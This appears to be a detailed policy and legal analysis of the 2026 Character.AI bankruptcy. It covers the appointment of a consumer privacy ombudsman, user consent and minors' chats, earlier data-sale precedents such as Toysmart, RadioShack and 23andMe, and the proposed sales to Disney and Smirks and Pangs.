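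The earlier versions matter most if one of them contained a stronger promise. If the 2023 policy promised never to give personal data to outsiders, the company would be selling chats it had collected under that promise. A user from 2023 has little more to rely on than a user from 2026 if the policy said nothing about sales. The FTC challenged a similar change in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, alleging that the company broke the law by applying a revised policy to data it already held. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) cites that case along with later FTC guidance that "[s]imply revising the language" of a policy isn't enough.

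Character.AI treats continued use of the service after a policy update as agreement to the new version, according to ConductAtlas' *Policy Change Notification*. This is weak consent even for active users, who may never open the policy. It cannot apply to people who left before August 2025 without deleting their accounts, because they did not continue using the service.

Some evidence suggests that the company gave notice of the August 2025 changes. TechIssuesToday's *Character AI ToS panic explained* (2025) reports that the company sent users notices about its new terms of service, and that some users worried on Reddit that it was about to sell their data to the highest bidder. But these notices don't prove that users learned of the sale clause, which was in a separate privacy policy, and they don't show whether users were told about the July 2026 update.

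The company may be able to answer part of the Trustee's question from its own files. Jones reports that it told its proposed buyer it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. If those records are accurate, an ombudsman could use them to separate older conversations from newer ones. The records may also matter to Kentucky's lawsuit. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*, the suit accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to refine its language model.

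### What a minor's consent is worth

Consent is weakest for children. In most US states, a person under 18 can usually back out of a contract, and federal law requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. According to Terms.Law, the policy states that the service isn't designed for children that young. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company failed to obtain parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that use. The attorney general also alleges that minors used the chatbots without their parents' knowledge, in which case their parents hadn't consented.

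The company's theory of continued use is also harder to apply to teenagers. The company banned open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so by July 2026 a teenager whose account it had correctly identified as a minor's could no longer use the feature that had produced the archive. The teenager could still use other features, such as Stories, but using them is poor evidence of agreeing to the sale of old conversations.

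None of this changes the test for requiring an ombudsman, which doesn't depend on whether anyone validly agreed to the policy. A clause that permits the sale of users' chats covers a 14-year-old's as well as an adult's. A user's age does matter under other laws, including state consumer protection law and the federal rules on children's data, and those laws give the states grounds to argue that a sale would be unlawful even if the privacy policy allows it.

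## How the ombudsman came to be appointed

The states first raised the idea of appointing a privacy ombudsman on 14 October 2026, and the U.S. Trustee formally asked for an appointment on 27 October. Three days later, the judge encouraged the company to accept an ombudsman but did not require it to. The judge had ordered an appointment by 18 November, when the U.S. Trustee filed a notice naming Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman.

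### The states' first two filings

Two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice of interest, telling the court they meant to take part in the case. Several had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states worried that a buyer could lift the company's restrictions on minors' access, because the company had adopted them voluntarily.

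Rijo reports that the notice listed nine conditions for any buyer but only reserved the right to seek an ombudsman. This caution made sense at the time because the company had not yet said whether users' conversations were for sale, and Disney, the only bidder it had named, wanted a technology licence and no user data.

Texas did not sign, although its attorney general had intervened over customer data in the Living.com and True.com cases. Florida, where Sewell Setzer lived, later joined the notice on its own.

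The states' next filing, on 23 October, objected to the proposed bidding rules because of Disney's terms. Disney would collect a $700,000 fee if another bidder beat it, and the states complained that even then Disney would keep Character.AI's former chief executive and staff, according to Rijo (2026), in *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*. Eight more states signed the objection on 28 October, bringing the total to the same 39 states and the District of Columbia. By then, the U.S. Trustee had asked for an ombudsman.

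### The U.S. Trustee's request

On 27 October the Trustee also objected to the bidding rules, but over privacy. The Trustee wrote that any sale of customer data "cannot be approved absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman". Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the filing paragraph by paragraph.

The Trustee accepted that Disney's bid did not appear to include personal information. The objection concerned the other assets, since the company was trying to sell substantially all of them, including the platform and its customer data. According to the Trustee, that data contained names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, locations, interests, payment information, chats, photos and biographies. The Trustee added that some of the data might concern users' health and that minors were or had been among the users.

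The quoted sentence overstates the law, because the Code does not require an ombudsman for a sale that the company's privacy policy permits. The Trustee's argument therefore depended on calling the policy ambiguous. The argument was stronger on practical grounds, because someone had to check the sale against the policy, any opt-outs and other applicable law before the judge could sensibly approve the transfer of millions of private conversations. Smalley reported that the ombudsman would make those checks.

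### The company's reply

Character Technologies answered the same day. Besides relying on its privacy policy, it argued that it had little cash and could not support a much longer process. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, it was also negotiating with the Trustee over its conditional offer to accept an ombudsman. So the company was mostly bargaining over the timing and terms of an appointment.

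The company probably had the better legal reading of its policy. It also correctly pointed out that Disney was not buying personally identifiable information. Nobody had publicly offered to buy the users' data at that point either, so the company could reasonably ask what an ombudsman would review.

The company had proposed a bid deadline of 20 November, an auction on 23 November and a sale hearing on 24 November. Because the Code requires the appointment at least seven days before the hearing, the Trustee would have had to name an ombudsman by 17 November, three days before the bids were due. Waiting to see whether anyone bid for the data would therefore have meant moving the hearing.

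The judge could also appoint an ombudsman without deciding what the policy meant, as the judge in the Celsius case had done. But in September 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge approved bidding rules for Walker Edison, an online furniture retailer, and declined to appoint an ombudsman (Zigterman, 2025, *Furniture Co. Avoids Privacy Ombudsman For Ch. 11 Auction*). Conversations with a therapist character reveal much more about a person than furniture purchases do, so the case for an ombudsman was stronger in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

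The argument about cash is weak if it refers to the ombudsman's fee. At August's rate, Character.AI lost more than the median ombudsman's fee every hour and a half. Even the most expensive ombudsman in Bradley's data cost slightly more than one day's losses, and less than half of what Disney stood to collect if another bidder beat it.

Delay would have cost far more, about $2 million in losses for each extra week, and if the company had run out of money, it might have had to shut the platform down before it could sell it. The risk of delay was a reason to appoint an ombudsman early, though it was also the company's best argument. An ombudsman can read old privacy policies and question the company's staff while bidders prepare their offers, without postponing the hearing.

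### The states join in

On 29 October the states filed a brief that adopted the Trustee's objection in full and added two paragraphs of their own argument. Rijo describes the brief as the states moving from reserving a right to making a demand.

They added that the company's sale motion did not make it "readily apparent" that the company wanted to sell the whole platform as well as Disney's licence. That may help explain why they had not asked for an ombudsman earlier. It also weakened the company's complaint about time, because if the company wanted a quick sale, it should have made clear what it was selling.

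### From encouragement to an order

Judge Brendan Shannon heard the dispute on 30 October. According to the news service MLex, the judge "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider engaging an ombudsman but did not require it to do so. Judges often use such language to get the parties to settle a point themselves, and a company that still needs the judge to approve its sale has good reason to follow the suggestion.

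The states had less success with their objections to the bidding rules, which Shannon was set to overrule, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). Disney would keep its $700,000 fee, and rivals would have to bid at least $21.7 million. But the bid deadline moved to 24 November and the auction to 1 December, which gave an ombudsman more time to work.

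The most important change after the hearing was that a buyer for the users' data appeared. On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder for the consumer platform, and Rijo says the buyer signed on 16 November. In October the company could say that the only offer excluded personal information, but by mid-November it had a contract that depended on moving users' chats to a new owner without asking for their consent.

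The Consumer Federation of America added to the pressure that week with a letter, which the court put on the public docket on 16 November. The federation warned that "data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors" could abuse the chats, as Rijo reports. The Trustee named Thomson two days later.

The new buyer may well have forced the appointment, but the published accounts give a date for the Trustee's notice and not for the judge's order. If Shannon signed the order in early November, before the company named Smirks and Pangs, the talks between the company and the Trustee are a better explanation.

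It is also unclear whether the company consented, but it probably did, or at least stopped resisting. It had already said that it might consent, it was negotiating with the Trustee, and the judge had told it what the court would prefer. Continuing to resist would have added legal fees and annoyed the judge, who had to approve the sale. In their announcements, the attorneys general credited their own warnings for the court's order, but that doesn't show whether the company consented, because a court can issue an order to record an agreement or to rule on a dispute.

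An agreed order would leave the dispute about the policy open, so the company could still argue at the sale hearing that its policy permits the transfer. If Shannon accepted that argument, section 363(b)(1) would not require the judge to consider whether anyone had shown that the sale would be unlawful, although the states could still raise the issue.

### Who deserves the credit

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced that he had "secured" an independent watchdog. According to Nguyen's release, the court acted at the urging of Rayfield and the other states. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, gave a similar account on 30 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

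The October filings suggest that the Trustee did more than the states to get the ombudsman appointed. The Trustee asked for one two days before the states did and wrote the legal argument that they adopted. The company was also negotiating with the Trustee. Shannon was prepared to overrule 40 attorneys general on the bidding rules, so their numbers were evidently not enough to win a dispute.

The Trustee took some of the most striking evidence in its objection, the chatbots' promises of confidentiality, from the states' notice of 14 October. The states also threatened to challenge any sale that lacked strong protections for personal data. This gave the company a practical reason to accept an ombudsman, because an independent expert's report might help it answer such a challenge.

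The Trustee seems to have made the request and supplied most of the legal argument, while the states added evidence and pressure. The Trustee's request might well have succeeded without the states, as it did in Celsius, but the states' two paragraphs seem less likely to have succeeded without the Trustee's objection.

The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the U.S. Trustee chose Thomson. The states had no power to do either.

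### What the order covers

According to Nguyen, the order has the ombudsman review sales of accounts, stored chats and other sensitive user information, as well as "AI-related assets and platform operations". This is much broader than the Code's restriction, which applies only to personally identifiable information. The table compares how the order and the Code treat different things the company might sell.

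| What is for sale | Does the Code's restriction cover it, if the policy prohibits the transfer? | Does the order cover it, as Oregon describes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with names and email addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Chats stored with those accounts | Probably | Yes |
| Chats with all names and addresses removed | Probably not | Yes |
| AI models trained on chats | Probably not | Yes |
| The running of the website and apps | No | Yes |

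The last three rows matter most. Under the Code alone, a seller could argue that an archive without names, or a model trained on one, needed no review. The order, as Oregon describes it, makes that argument much harder. It may even extend Thomson's review to Disney's licence, because Disney is buying rights to some of an AI company's technology, though it would receive no user accounts.

"Platform operations" is the vaguest item. It could let Thomson ask how the new owner would run the service, such as whether it would keep the limits on minors that the states fear a buyer will lift. It could also mean only that she should look at the platform's data when the platform is sold.

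This description comes from attorneys general who wanted a broad review, and Jackson's release uses almost the same words as Oregon's. The order may contain limits that the press releases leave out.

Parties sometimes negotiate a wider remit for the ombudsman than the Code requires. The genetic testing company 23andMe first proposed hiring its own "customer data representative" with a narrower task in its 2025 bankruptcy. It then agreed with the states on an ombudsman who could also review its security policies and its handling of customers' genetic information, according to Claims Journal's *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* (2025). The Character.AI order covers more kinds of assets than the Code does, but Oregon describes a review tied to proposed sales and does not mention a general review of how the company protects its data today.

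### Lucy Thomson and the time she has

Jones lists the 18 November notice as the U.S. Trustee's filing appointing Lucy L. Thomson. Oregon calls her a data privacy expert in its release, which spells her surname "Thompson". The Code does not require such expertise, but it is especially useful here because Thomson has no time to learn the subject on the job.

The ombudsman has 19 days between her appointment and the start of the sale hearing on 7 December, including 11 full working days once Thanksgiving is excluded. The hearing's postponement from 3 December gave her four of those 19 days. If the Trustee had appointed her on the day of the October hearing, she would have had twice as long, 38 days.

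She had less than those 19 days to examine the deal itself. When she started, the company was still trying to keep the buyer's backers secret. Dupré reports that it revealed the following week, as the judge required, that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs. The company announced the winning bids on 2 December, five days before the hearing.

The terms had also changed by then. The states had objected to an earlier proposal that covered minors' chats, but the company now says the deal excludes under-18 accounts and their data (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*). It is unclear whether Thomson had any part in this change. The change gives her something new to check, because the exclusion protects only minors whom the company has identified as minors.

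Much of what the ombudsman needs is in documents that an experienced person could review in the time available. She can compare the versions of the privacy policy, read the sale contract, and request the company's records of where its training data came from. She can also ask how the company told users about policy changes and how it decides which accounts belong to minors. The Trustee asked for much of the policy history in October, so the company has had plenty of notice.

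The archive is too large for Thomson to review in full. Spending one second on each of the 21 million US accounts would take about eight months without a break. She can look at samples, but she can't establish what the archive contains, how many accounts listed as adults' belong to children, or whether the models have memorised anything that users told them. Testing the models would take time, technical staff and access to the systems. She will mostly have to rely on what the company tells her, and she can say so to the judge.

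Thomson's findings do not appear to be public as of 6 December. Jackson's release says that the ombudsman will file reports identifying privacy problems and proposing protections before any assets are sold, but it gives no date. The Code sets no deadline for a written report, so the ombudsman's recommendations could arrive late enough to leave the company, the buyer and the states little time to respond before Shannon decides.

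## What privacy ombudsmen changed in earlier bankruptcies

Privacy ombudsmen have usually changed the terms of a data sale without stopping it. In Toysmart and XY Magazine, customer records were destroyed mainly because of pressure from regulators, rather than an ombudsman's report. In 2015, RadioShack's ombudsman helped reduce the customer data that the buyer received. In 23andMe's 2025 bankruptcy, the ombudsman wanted the company to ask customers for their consent, but the judge refused to require it.

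### Toysmart and XY Magazine

Toysmart had a list of more than 250,000 customers, according to *FTC Takes Toysmart to Court* (Olavsrud, 2000). The list held names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences, and family profiles with children's names and birthdates. Toysmart had told people who registered that their information "will never be shared with a third party". In May 2000 it closed and advertised the list for sale together with its stock and office furniture. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC, which sued in July.

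The two sides settled within weeks. The terms the FTC announced allowed Toysmart to sell the list only as part of the whole website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to take over Toysmart's obligations to its customers. The buyer would have to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' opt-in consent before using their old information in new ways. If the court did not approve such a sale or a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the records.

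The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Orson Swindle voted against it because it allowed the kind of sale Toysmart had promised never to make, arguing that "'never' really means never". Sheila Anthony, the other dissenter, wanted customers to be notified and given a choice before another company received their details. Massachusetts and 46 other states objected to the settlement in the bankruptcy court, as Bradley notes.

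Judge Carol Kenner did not approve it. In August 2000 she put off a ruling until a buyer acceptable to the creditors came forward, according to Internet News' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. Buena Vista Internet Group, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart, had offered $50,000, but the creditors held out for more before accepting the offer the following January. Buena Vista paid to have the list destroyed and never received it, because Kenner required Toysmart's lawyers to keep it until the creditors' claims were satisfied and then destroy it, as *FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001) describes.

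The $50,000 payment came to about 20 cents per customer. Disney sells films and toys to families, so it had an obvious reason to pay to end a scandal about children's data, but few bankrupt companies have an owner with such a reason.

XY, a magazine and website for gay teenagers and young men, had promised never to give its readers' information to anybody. When its founder went bankrupt in 2010, former business partners tried to get the subscriber records and website profiles. In a letter that July, David Vladeck, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, warned that transferring or using the records could break federal consumer protection law. He urged the parties to destroy them, which they agreed to do.

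Selling to a qualified buyer would have done little to protect XY's readers. Some had signed up as teenagers living with parents who didn't know they were gay, and they were at risk if anyone held a list of their names, even another publisher with the same audience and privacy policy. Conversations with a therapist chatbot carry a similar risk, which makes them closer to XY's records than to Toysmart's.

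### RadioShack

RadioShack, an electronics chain, put the personal information of more than 117 million people up for sale in its 2015 bankruptcy, according to Bradley. Most of it was information from ordinary shopping, such as names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers and purchase records. The company had promised online not to sell this information to anyone, and signs in its shops said it took pride in not selling its mailing list.

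The buyer, General Wireless, was also taking over the brand and many of the shops, so it looked much like a qualified buyer. Jessica Rich, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to the ombudsman, Elise Frejka, that conditions like Toysmart's would greatly diminish the agency's concerns. Rich accepted that bankruptcy "presents special circumstances", including the need to raise money for creditors.

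Texas and other states sought more protections and won them in a mediation that involved Frejka. General Wireless received email addresses only for customers who had been in touch with RadioShack in the previous two years, and it received no phone or payment card numbers. Customers could opt out of the transfer, General Wireless agreed to follow RadioShack's privacy policy, and RadioShack had to destroy most of the remaining data. Judge Brendan Shannon, who is now hearing the Character.AI case, approved the sale.

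Frejka's fees came to $119,861, or about a tenth of a cent for each person in the database. The case is probably the best example of an ombudsman's work improving a sale, but Bradley credits the ombudsman "[t]ogether with regulators" and adds that regulators and the press are rarely as active as they were in that case.

General Wireless itself went bankrupt in 2017, less than two years after the purchase. Any protection that depends on the buyer's good behaviour has to still hold if the buyer fails, which is a real possibility for a company that has just bought a struggling business.

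### 23andMe's ombudsman asks for consent

23andMe, a genetic testing company, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It held saliva samples, DNA results, names and email addresses for about 15 million people. Its website repeatedly told customers that they controlled their genetic information, and earlier versions of its privacy statement said it did not sell individuals' data without explicit consent. But every version since 2007 had also warned that the company might sell personal information in a merger or asset sale, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025). Character.AI's users received a similar combination of general reassurance and a specific sale clause.

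The parties presented their agreement on an ombudsman to the court on 29 April, according to *The 23andMe Bankruptcy* (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025). The U.S. Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, who filed his report on 11 June. The report was more than 200 pages long, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025).

Richards counted everything 23andMe had told customers about privacy, including statements on its website and blog, as part of its policy. On that basis, he could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with the policy. He also could not rule out that the sale would break state genetic privacy laws, many of which require a testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring genetic data.

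He proposed three possible safeguards, from the most protective to the least:

1. 23andMe would ask each customer for consent before transferring that customer's data, even if no law required it.
2. The buyer would take possession of all the data but could not use a customer's data until that customer consented.
3. Customers would receive actual notice of the sale, with an explanation of how to delete their data.

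Richards based his call for "separate and affirmative" consent partly on messages from worried customers, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*. He also wanted the buyer to promise not to use genetic data against customers' best interests, and to delete the accounts of people who had died and those who had stopped logging in and did not answer emails.

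The buyer changed two days after he filed. Regeneron, a drug company, had won an auction in May with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business back, then offered $305 million. On 13 June, Regeneron declined to bid again, so TTAM won.

TTAM promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' rights to delete their data and opt out of research. It also agreed to:

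- obey privacy laws even where they exempt non-profits;
- keep personal information from insurance companies;
- accept limits on future sales of the business;
- set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days;
- give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.

Judge Brian Walsh noted that TTAM's agreement to certain terms had made some of Richards's recommendations unnecessary. This suggests that Richards, the ombudsman, had some influence, but the states were pressing for protections at the same time, so his effect is hard to separate from theirs.

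### Why the judge did not require consent

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the 23andMe sale. Many settled or stopped opposing it before the hearing ended, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object. Each has a law requiring express consent for transfers of genetic data, so they argued that 23andMe had to ask every customer in their states for consent.

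23andMe responded by restructuring the sale, which its contract with TTAM already allowed. It would move its data and other assets into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh decided that moving the assets did not need consent because the subsidiary would carry on the business, and that selling the subsidiary did not need it because the state laws do not regulate who owns a testing company. The states complained that the result was the same as a direct sale, which would have raised the consent problem directly. Walsh said neither side's argument was "preposterous" but ruled for the company.

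Richards had also recommended requiring customers' consent even if the law did not require it. Walsh refused, reasoning that customers would be dealing with the same business, staff and privacy policies as before, so the sale changed little for them. He also found that a consent requirement might have led TTAM to withdraw or pay less, since Wojcicki testified that customers in California and Texas alone equalled about three years of growth.

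The third reason was that 23andMe could avoid a consent requirement by proposing a reorganisation plan that made TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself. No data would then change hands, so nobody would have to consent. That would have taken months and cost perhaps $20 million, and TTAM's new privacy promises would not have applied. Walsh concluded that if he ordered the company to seek consent, it would probably never do so.

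This is a sensible prediction of what the company would have done. It also shows how little leverage an ombudsman has when the seller can get the same result in a way the ombudsman law doesn't cover. The first reason depends much more on the facts of the case, and would be weaker if the buyer had no prior connection to the business or planned to use the data differently.

Walsh rejected the best-interests promise because he could not see who would enforce it or which court would settle disputes. He referred the proposals about dead customers to TTAM's leaders but did not make the proposals conditions, because nobody had given him evidence about the company's existing practice.

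Two of his rulings bear on Character.AI, although a Missouri court's decision does not bind a judge in Delaware. He held that the relevant "policy" is the formal privacy policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing, which excludes older versions and reassuring statements made elsewhere. Under that ruling, a chatbot's promise of confidentiality doesn't count. But he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy frees a bankrupt company from state privacy law. The states can therefore cite that second ruling against Character.AI's sale even if the company is right about its own policy. They would need to rely on a different law, though, because the state laws at issue in 23andMe cover only genetic testing companies.

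About 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the June hearing. That is a large number given that people had to find and use the right to delete themselves, and the deletions probably kept more data from the buyer than anything in the sale order did. Walsh acknowledged that other customers could not or would not delete their accounts, because they had lost their login details, ignored their email or died.

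The judge found that the sale complied with the company's privacy policy (White and Williams, *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*) and approved it on 27 June. On 7 July he refused California's request to pause it during an appeal (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Judge Denies California Bid to Pause State Data Transfer*, 2025). TTAM then got the data of everyone who had not deleted it. *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that customers may be relieved to see the same leadership in charge, but warns that existing laws do not fully protect genetic data and that companies will sell it again.

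### What ombudsmen usually recommend

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones because ordinary cases rarely draw 30 states to the hearing. The best evidence on the ordinary ones comes from Bradley's two studies of the same 141 cases. Lucy Thomson, the Character.AI ombudsman, served in 24 of those cases, more than anyone else.

Bradley, in *Privacy for Sale* (2023), found that ombudsmen generally let sales go ahead, even contrary to a company's promises, on conditions borrowed from the Toysmart settlement. Most reports required that:

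- the buyer take the whole business and run the same type of business;
- the buyer use the data for the same purpose as the seller;
- the buyer follow the seller's privacy policy;
- customers receive some form of notice and a chance to opt out.

Most reports also restricted later changes to the privacy policy. Ombudsmen often imposed these conditions even when the seller's policy arguably allowed a freer sale. Few reports permitted the sale of a customer list on its own, and none permitted a sale to a data broker, a company that buys and sells personal information. Judges and the parties generally accepted the recommendations.

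These conditions became standard even though they come from a settlement that two FTC commissioners and 47 states opposed, that the judge did not approve, and that never governed a sale. But they gave ombudsmen something to follow in an area with very little law.

The high acceptance rate doesn't show that ombudsmen changed much. As Bradley points out, many sales had a qualified buyer from the start, perhaps often because a company in the same business would pay the most. The absence of data brokers could mean that ombudsmen deterred them, or that they seldom bid. Bradley thinks the evidence suggests that ombudsmen won better protection in at least some cases, which is probably a safe claim.

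The reports are also less tailored to each case than their length suggests. The median report is 15 pages, much of it quotation or text reused from earlier reports. One ombudsman applied largely the same analysis to an online retailer, an outdoor-gear shop and a specialist pharmacy. The ombudsman acknowledged that the two retailers' customers would lose some privacy, but found "no loss of privacy to consumers" in the pharmacy case, although buying medicine reveals far more about a person than buying outdoor gear.

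Bradley does not blame ombudsmen for copying, because lawyers routinely reuse good text and starting afresh would waste creditors' money. Copying is fair when the cases are alike, but it is more worrying when an ombudsman applies a template written for shoppers' addresses to medical records, because the ombudsman may never ask what is different about them.

Reports do impose somewhat tighter restrictions on health, financial and other highly personal information, according to Bradley, but they still generally permit the transfer.

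### Which conditions suit intimate conversations

The standard conditions are suited to cases where the customer's main risk is misuse of their data after the sale. When one shop sells its mailing list to another, customers may get unwanted advertising, and the buyer's promise to follow the old privacy policy addresses most of that risk. People who confided in a chatbot also have reason to care who can read what they wrote, even if the new owner never sends them anything.

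| Condition | For a mailing list | For intimate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer in the same business | Works well, since customers hear from a similar shop | Keeps the service running, but a new owner still holds the conversations |
| Buyer follows the old policy | Works if the policy was strict | Does little if the old policy already allowed broad uses |
| Notice and opt-out | Usually enough, since a missed email costs little | Fails people who left, changed their email address or died |
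| Opt-in before new uses | Useful | Essential, since new uses are a large part of the risk |
| Opt-in before the transfer | Often more trouble than it is worth | Gives the best protection, but somebody must decide what happens to the data of people who don't reply |
| Deletion of data the buyer doesn't need | Works well, as in RadioShack | Works for abandoned accounts, but active users may want to keep their history |

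RadioShack's solution would be hard to apply to a chatbot company. General Wireless wanted to send people offers, which required only a recent email address, so it gave up most of the database without losing much. A chatbot company's buyer wants the conversations, because returning users expect their characters to remember them. Removing phone and card numbers would still leave the conversations, which are the most private part of the archive.

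Richards's second option seems to fit chatbots best. The buyer would receive the accounts but could not read or use anyone's conversations until that person logged in and agreed. Active users would see the request the next time they opened the app and could keep their history with one extra click. The platform could keep running while users responded.

The option needs a deadline for people who never reply. Without one, the buyer would keep their conversations, and a hacker or a later owner could get them. Deleting those conversations after, say, six months would protect people who forgot they had an account. Some would lose messages they would have liked to keep, but most people who haven't opened an app in years would probably accept that.

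A buyer would object that this lowers the value of what it is buying, as TTAM might have. The objection is weaker for abandoned accounts because they bring in no subscription or advertising revenue, so a buyer who only wants to run the platform should lose little by deleting them. A buyer who resists strongly may have some other use for the text, and the ombudsman should ask what it is.

No consent rule deals properly with what users said about other people. Someone who told a chatbot about a sister's abortion can consent on their own behalf, but the sister has no account and will never receive the notice. A right to opt out does not protect her, but deletion and strict limits on who may read the conversations do.

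### Whether ombudsmen come too late and change too little

Critics say that ombudsmen arrive when the deal is nearly done, and the figures support them. The median time from appointment to first report was 15 days in Bradley's sample, so Thomson's 19 days are about normal. In 28 of the 141 cases, about a fifth, the ombudsman had less than a week. The ombudsman in the bankruptcy of Gander Mountain, an outdoor-goods chain, learned the auction result on a Friday afternoon and had four days, including the weekend, to analyse it.

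More time would help, but the 23andMe case suggests that a lack of time isn't the main problem. Richards had about three weeks after Regeneron's winning bid was announced, according to Bloomberg Government's *23andMe's Genetic Data Trove Rests on Professor as Protector* (2025), and Walsh called his report "thorough and detailed". The bidding then reopened, and a different buyer won. The court still rejected his recommendations, which Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs* counts among the main features of the ruling. An ombudsman who reports late has little chance to influence a deal, but the deal may change after an early report.

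The other complaint is that ombudsmen rarely block a sale. In nearly every report in Bradley's sample, the ombudsman adjusted the sale but let it proceed. In six reports, ombudsmen openly weighed customers' privacy against the money the sale would raise, and in another 21 they referred to "practical considerations". One ombudsman declined to ask for notice and consent partly because of the company's financial pressure and the "relatively low sales price". Another wrote that a liquidating shop's customer lists "should not go to waste".

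Thomson used similar language in a 2018 report on the company ActiveCare, writing that her recommendations "strike an appropriate balance" between privacy rights and practical considerations. She is therefore more likely to propose conditions for the Character.AI sale than to oppose it outright.

Bradley argues that this happens because almost everyone an ombudsman deals with wants the sale to close. State attorneys general change this when they take part, and Bradley finds that cases involving them seem to end more often in failed deals and destroyed data. Toysmart fits that pattern, and RadioShack partly fits it.

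But counting blocked sales may understate what ombudsmen achieve. A data broker who expects an objection may not bid, and a seller who expects an ombudsman may write the usual conditions into the contract beforehand. When the U.S. Trustee complained that Ignite Restaurant Group had ignored privacy in its 2017 sale plans, the company offered to make any buyer follow Ignite's privacy policy, keep the data secure and get customers' express consent for new uses. Ignite apparently never had an ombudsman, but its customers got many of the protections one would have recommended.

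Blocking a sale can also be the wrong result if the alternative is closing the business. When the asset is a list of past bicycle buyers, ombudsmen have reason to look first for conditions that would allow the sale.

The case for privacy ombudsmen is also stronger when 23andMe's sale is compared with one that had no privacy review. Walsh knew of only one other section 363 sale of genetic data, by the testing company Invitae in 2024, and nobody in that case objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. 23andMe's customers did fairly well by comparison, even though the judge rejected the protection Richards most wanted for them.

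The outcomes in RadioShack and 23andMe probably differed more because of what each buyer needed than because of the quality of the ombudsmen. States put strong pressure on both sales. General Wireless gave up most of the records it was offered because it could do without them, while TTAM was buying a business that consisted largely of customer data. Anyone buying Character.AI's platform to keep it running is closer to TTAM's position, at least for active users.

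## What would be sold, to whom and on what terms

Character Technologies has agreed to two deals. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and would receive no user accounts or chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would pay more than $32 million, mostly in cash, for the Character.AI platform and its users' accounts and chats. As of 6 December, Judge Shannon had approved neither deal.

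### The two deals

The table compares the deals as the company described them in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The cash figure and Disney's exclusions come from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash, and over $32 million in total |
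| Technology | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of it | The AI models, website and apps |
| Other assets | Some of the company's legal claims | The brand and certain other assets |
| User data | None | Accounts and chats, except those of under-18 users |

A non-exclusive licence lets Disney use the technology without stopping the company from selling it to somebody else. Smirks and Pangs can therefore buy the AI models while Disney keeps the right to use whatever its licence covers. If the licensed technology includes models that the company trained on users' chats, Disney might still benefit from those chats indirectly.

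Disney signed a transition services agreement with the company on 18 September, 24 days before the bankruptcy filing, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The proposed court order for Disney's deal treats that agreement and the licence as a "single, interrelated, and integrated transaction", so the judge would be approving both.

Disney has also said it will hire most of Character.AI's employees, as Dupré reports. Smirks and Pangs has to hire only one, the company's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Smirks and Pangs may well hire others, but many of the people who know how the age checks and deletion tools work could end up at Disney.

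### What the platform buyer would receive

On 14 November the company filed a schedule of the assets it proposed to sell to Smirks and Pangs. The main items, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, are:

- the Character.AI website, apps and brand;
- all the AI models and their weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
- users' account information and chat content;
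- advertising and analytics data, and the accounts the company uses to earn money from third-party advertisements;
- records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks;
- nine patents;
- 55 contracts with other businesses.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' October notice gives a more detailed description of the user data: account details, the text of conversations and audio calls, behavioural data, device identifiers and subscribers' payment information. The IP addresses linked to the chats usually give a rough location, and an internet provider can often match one to a household.

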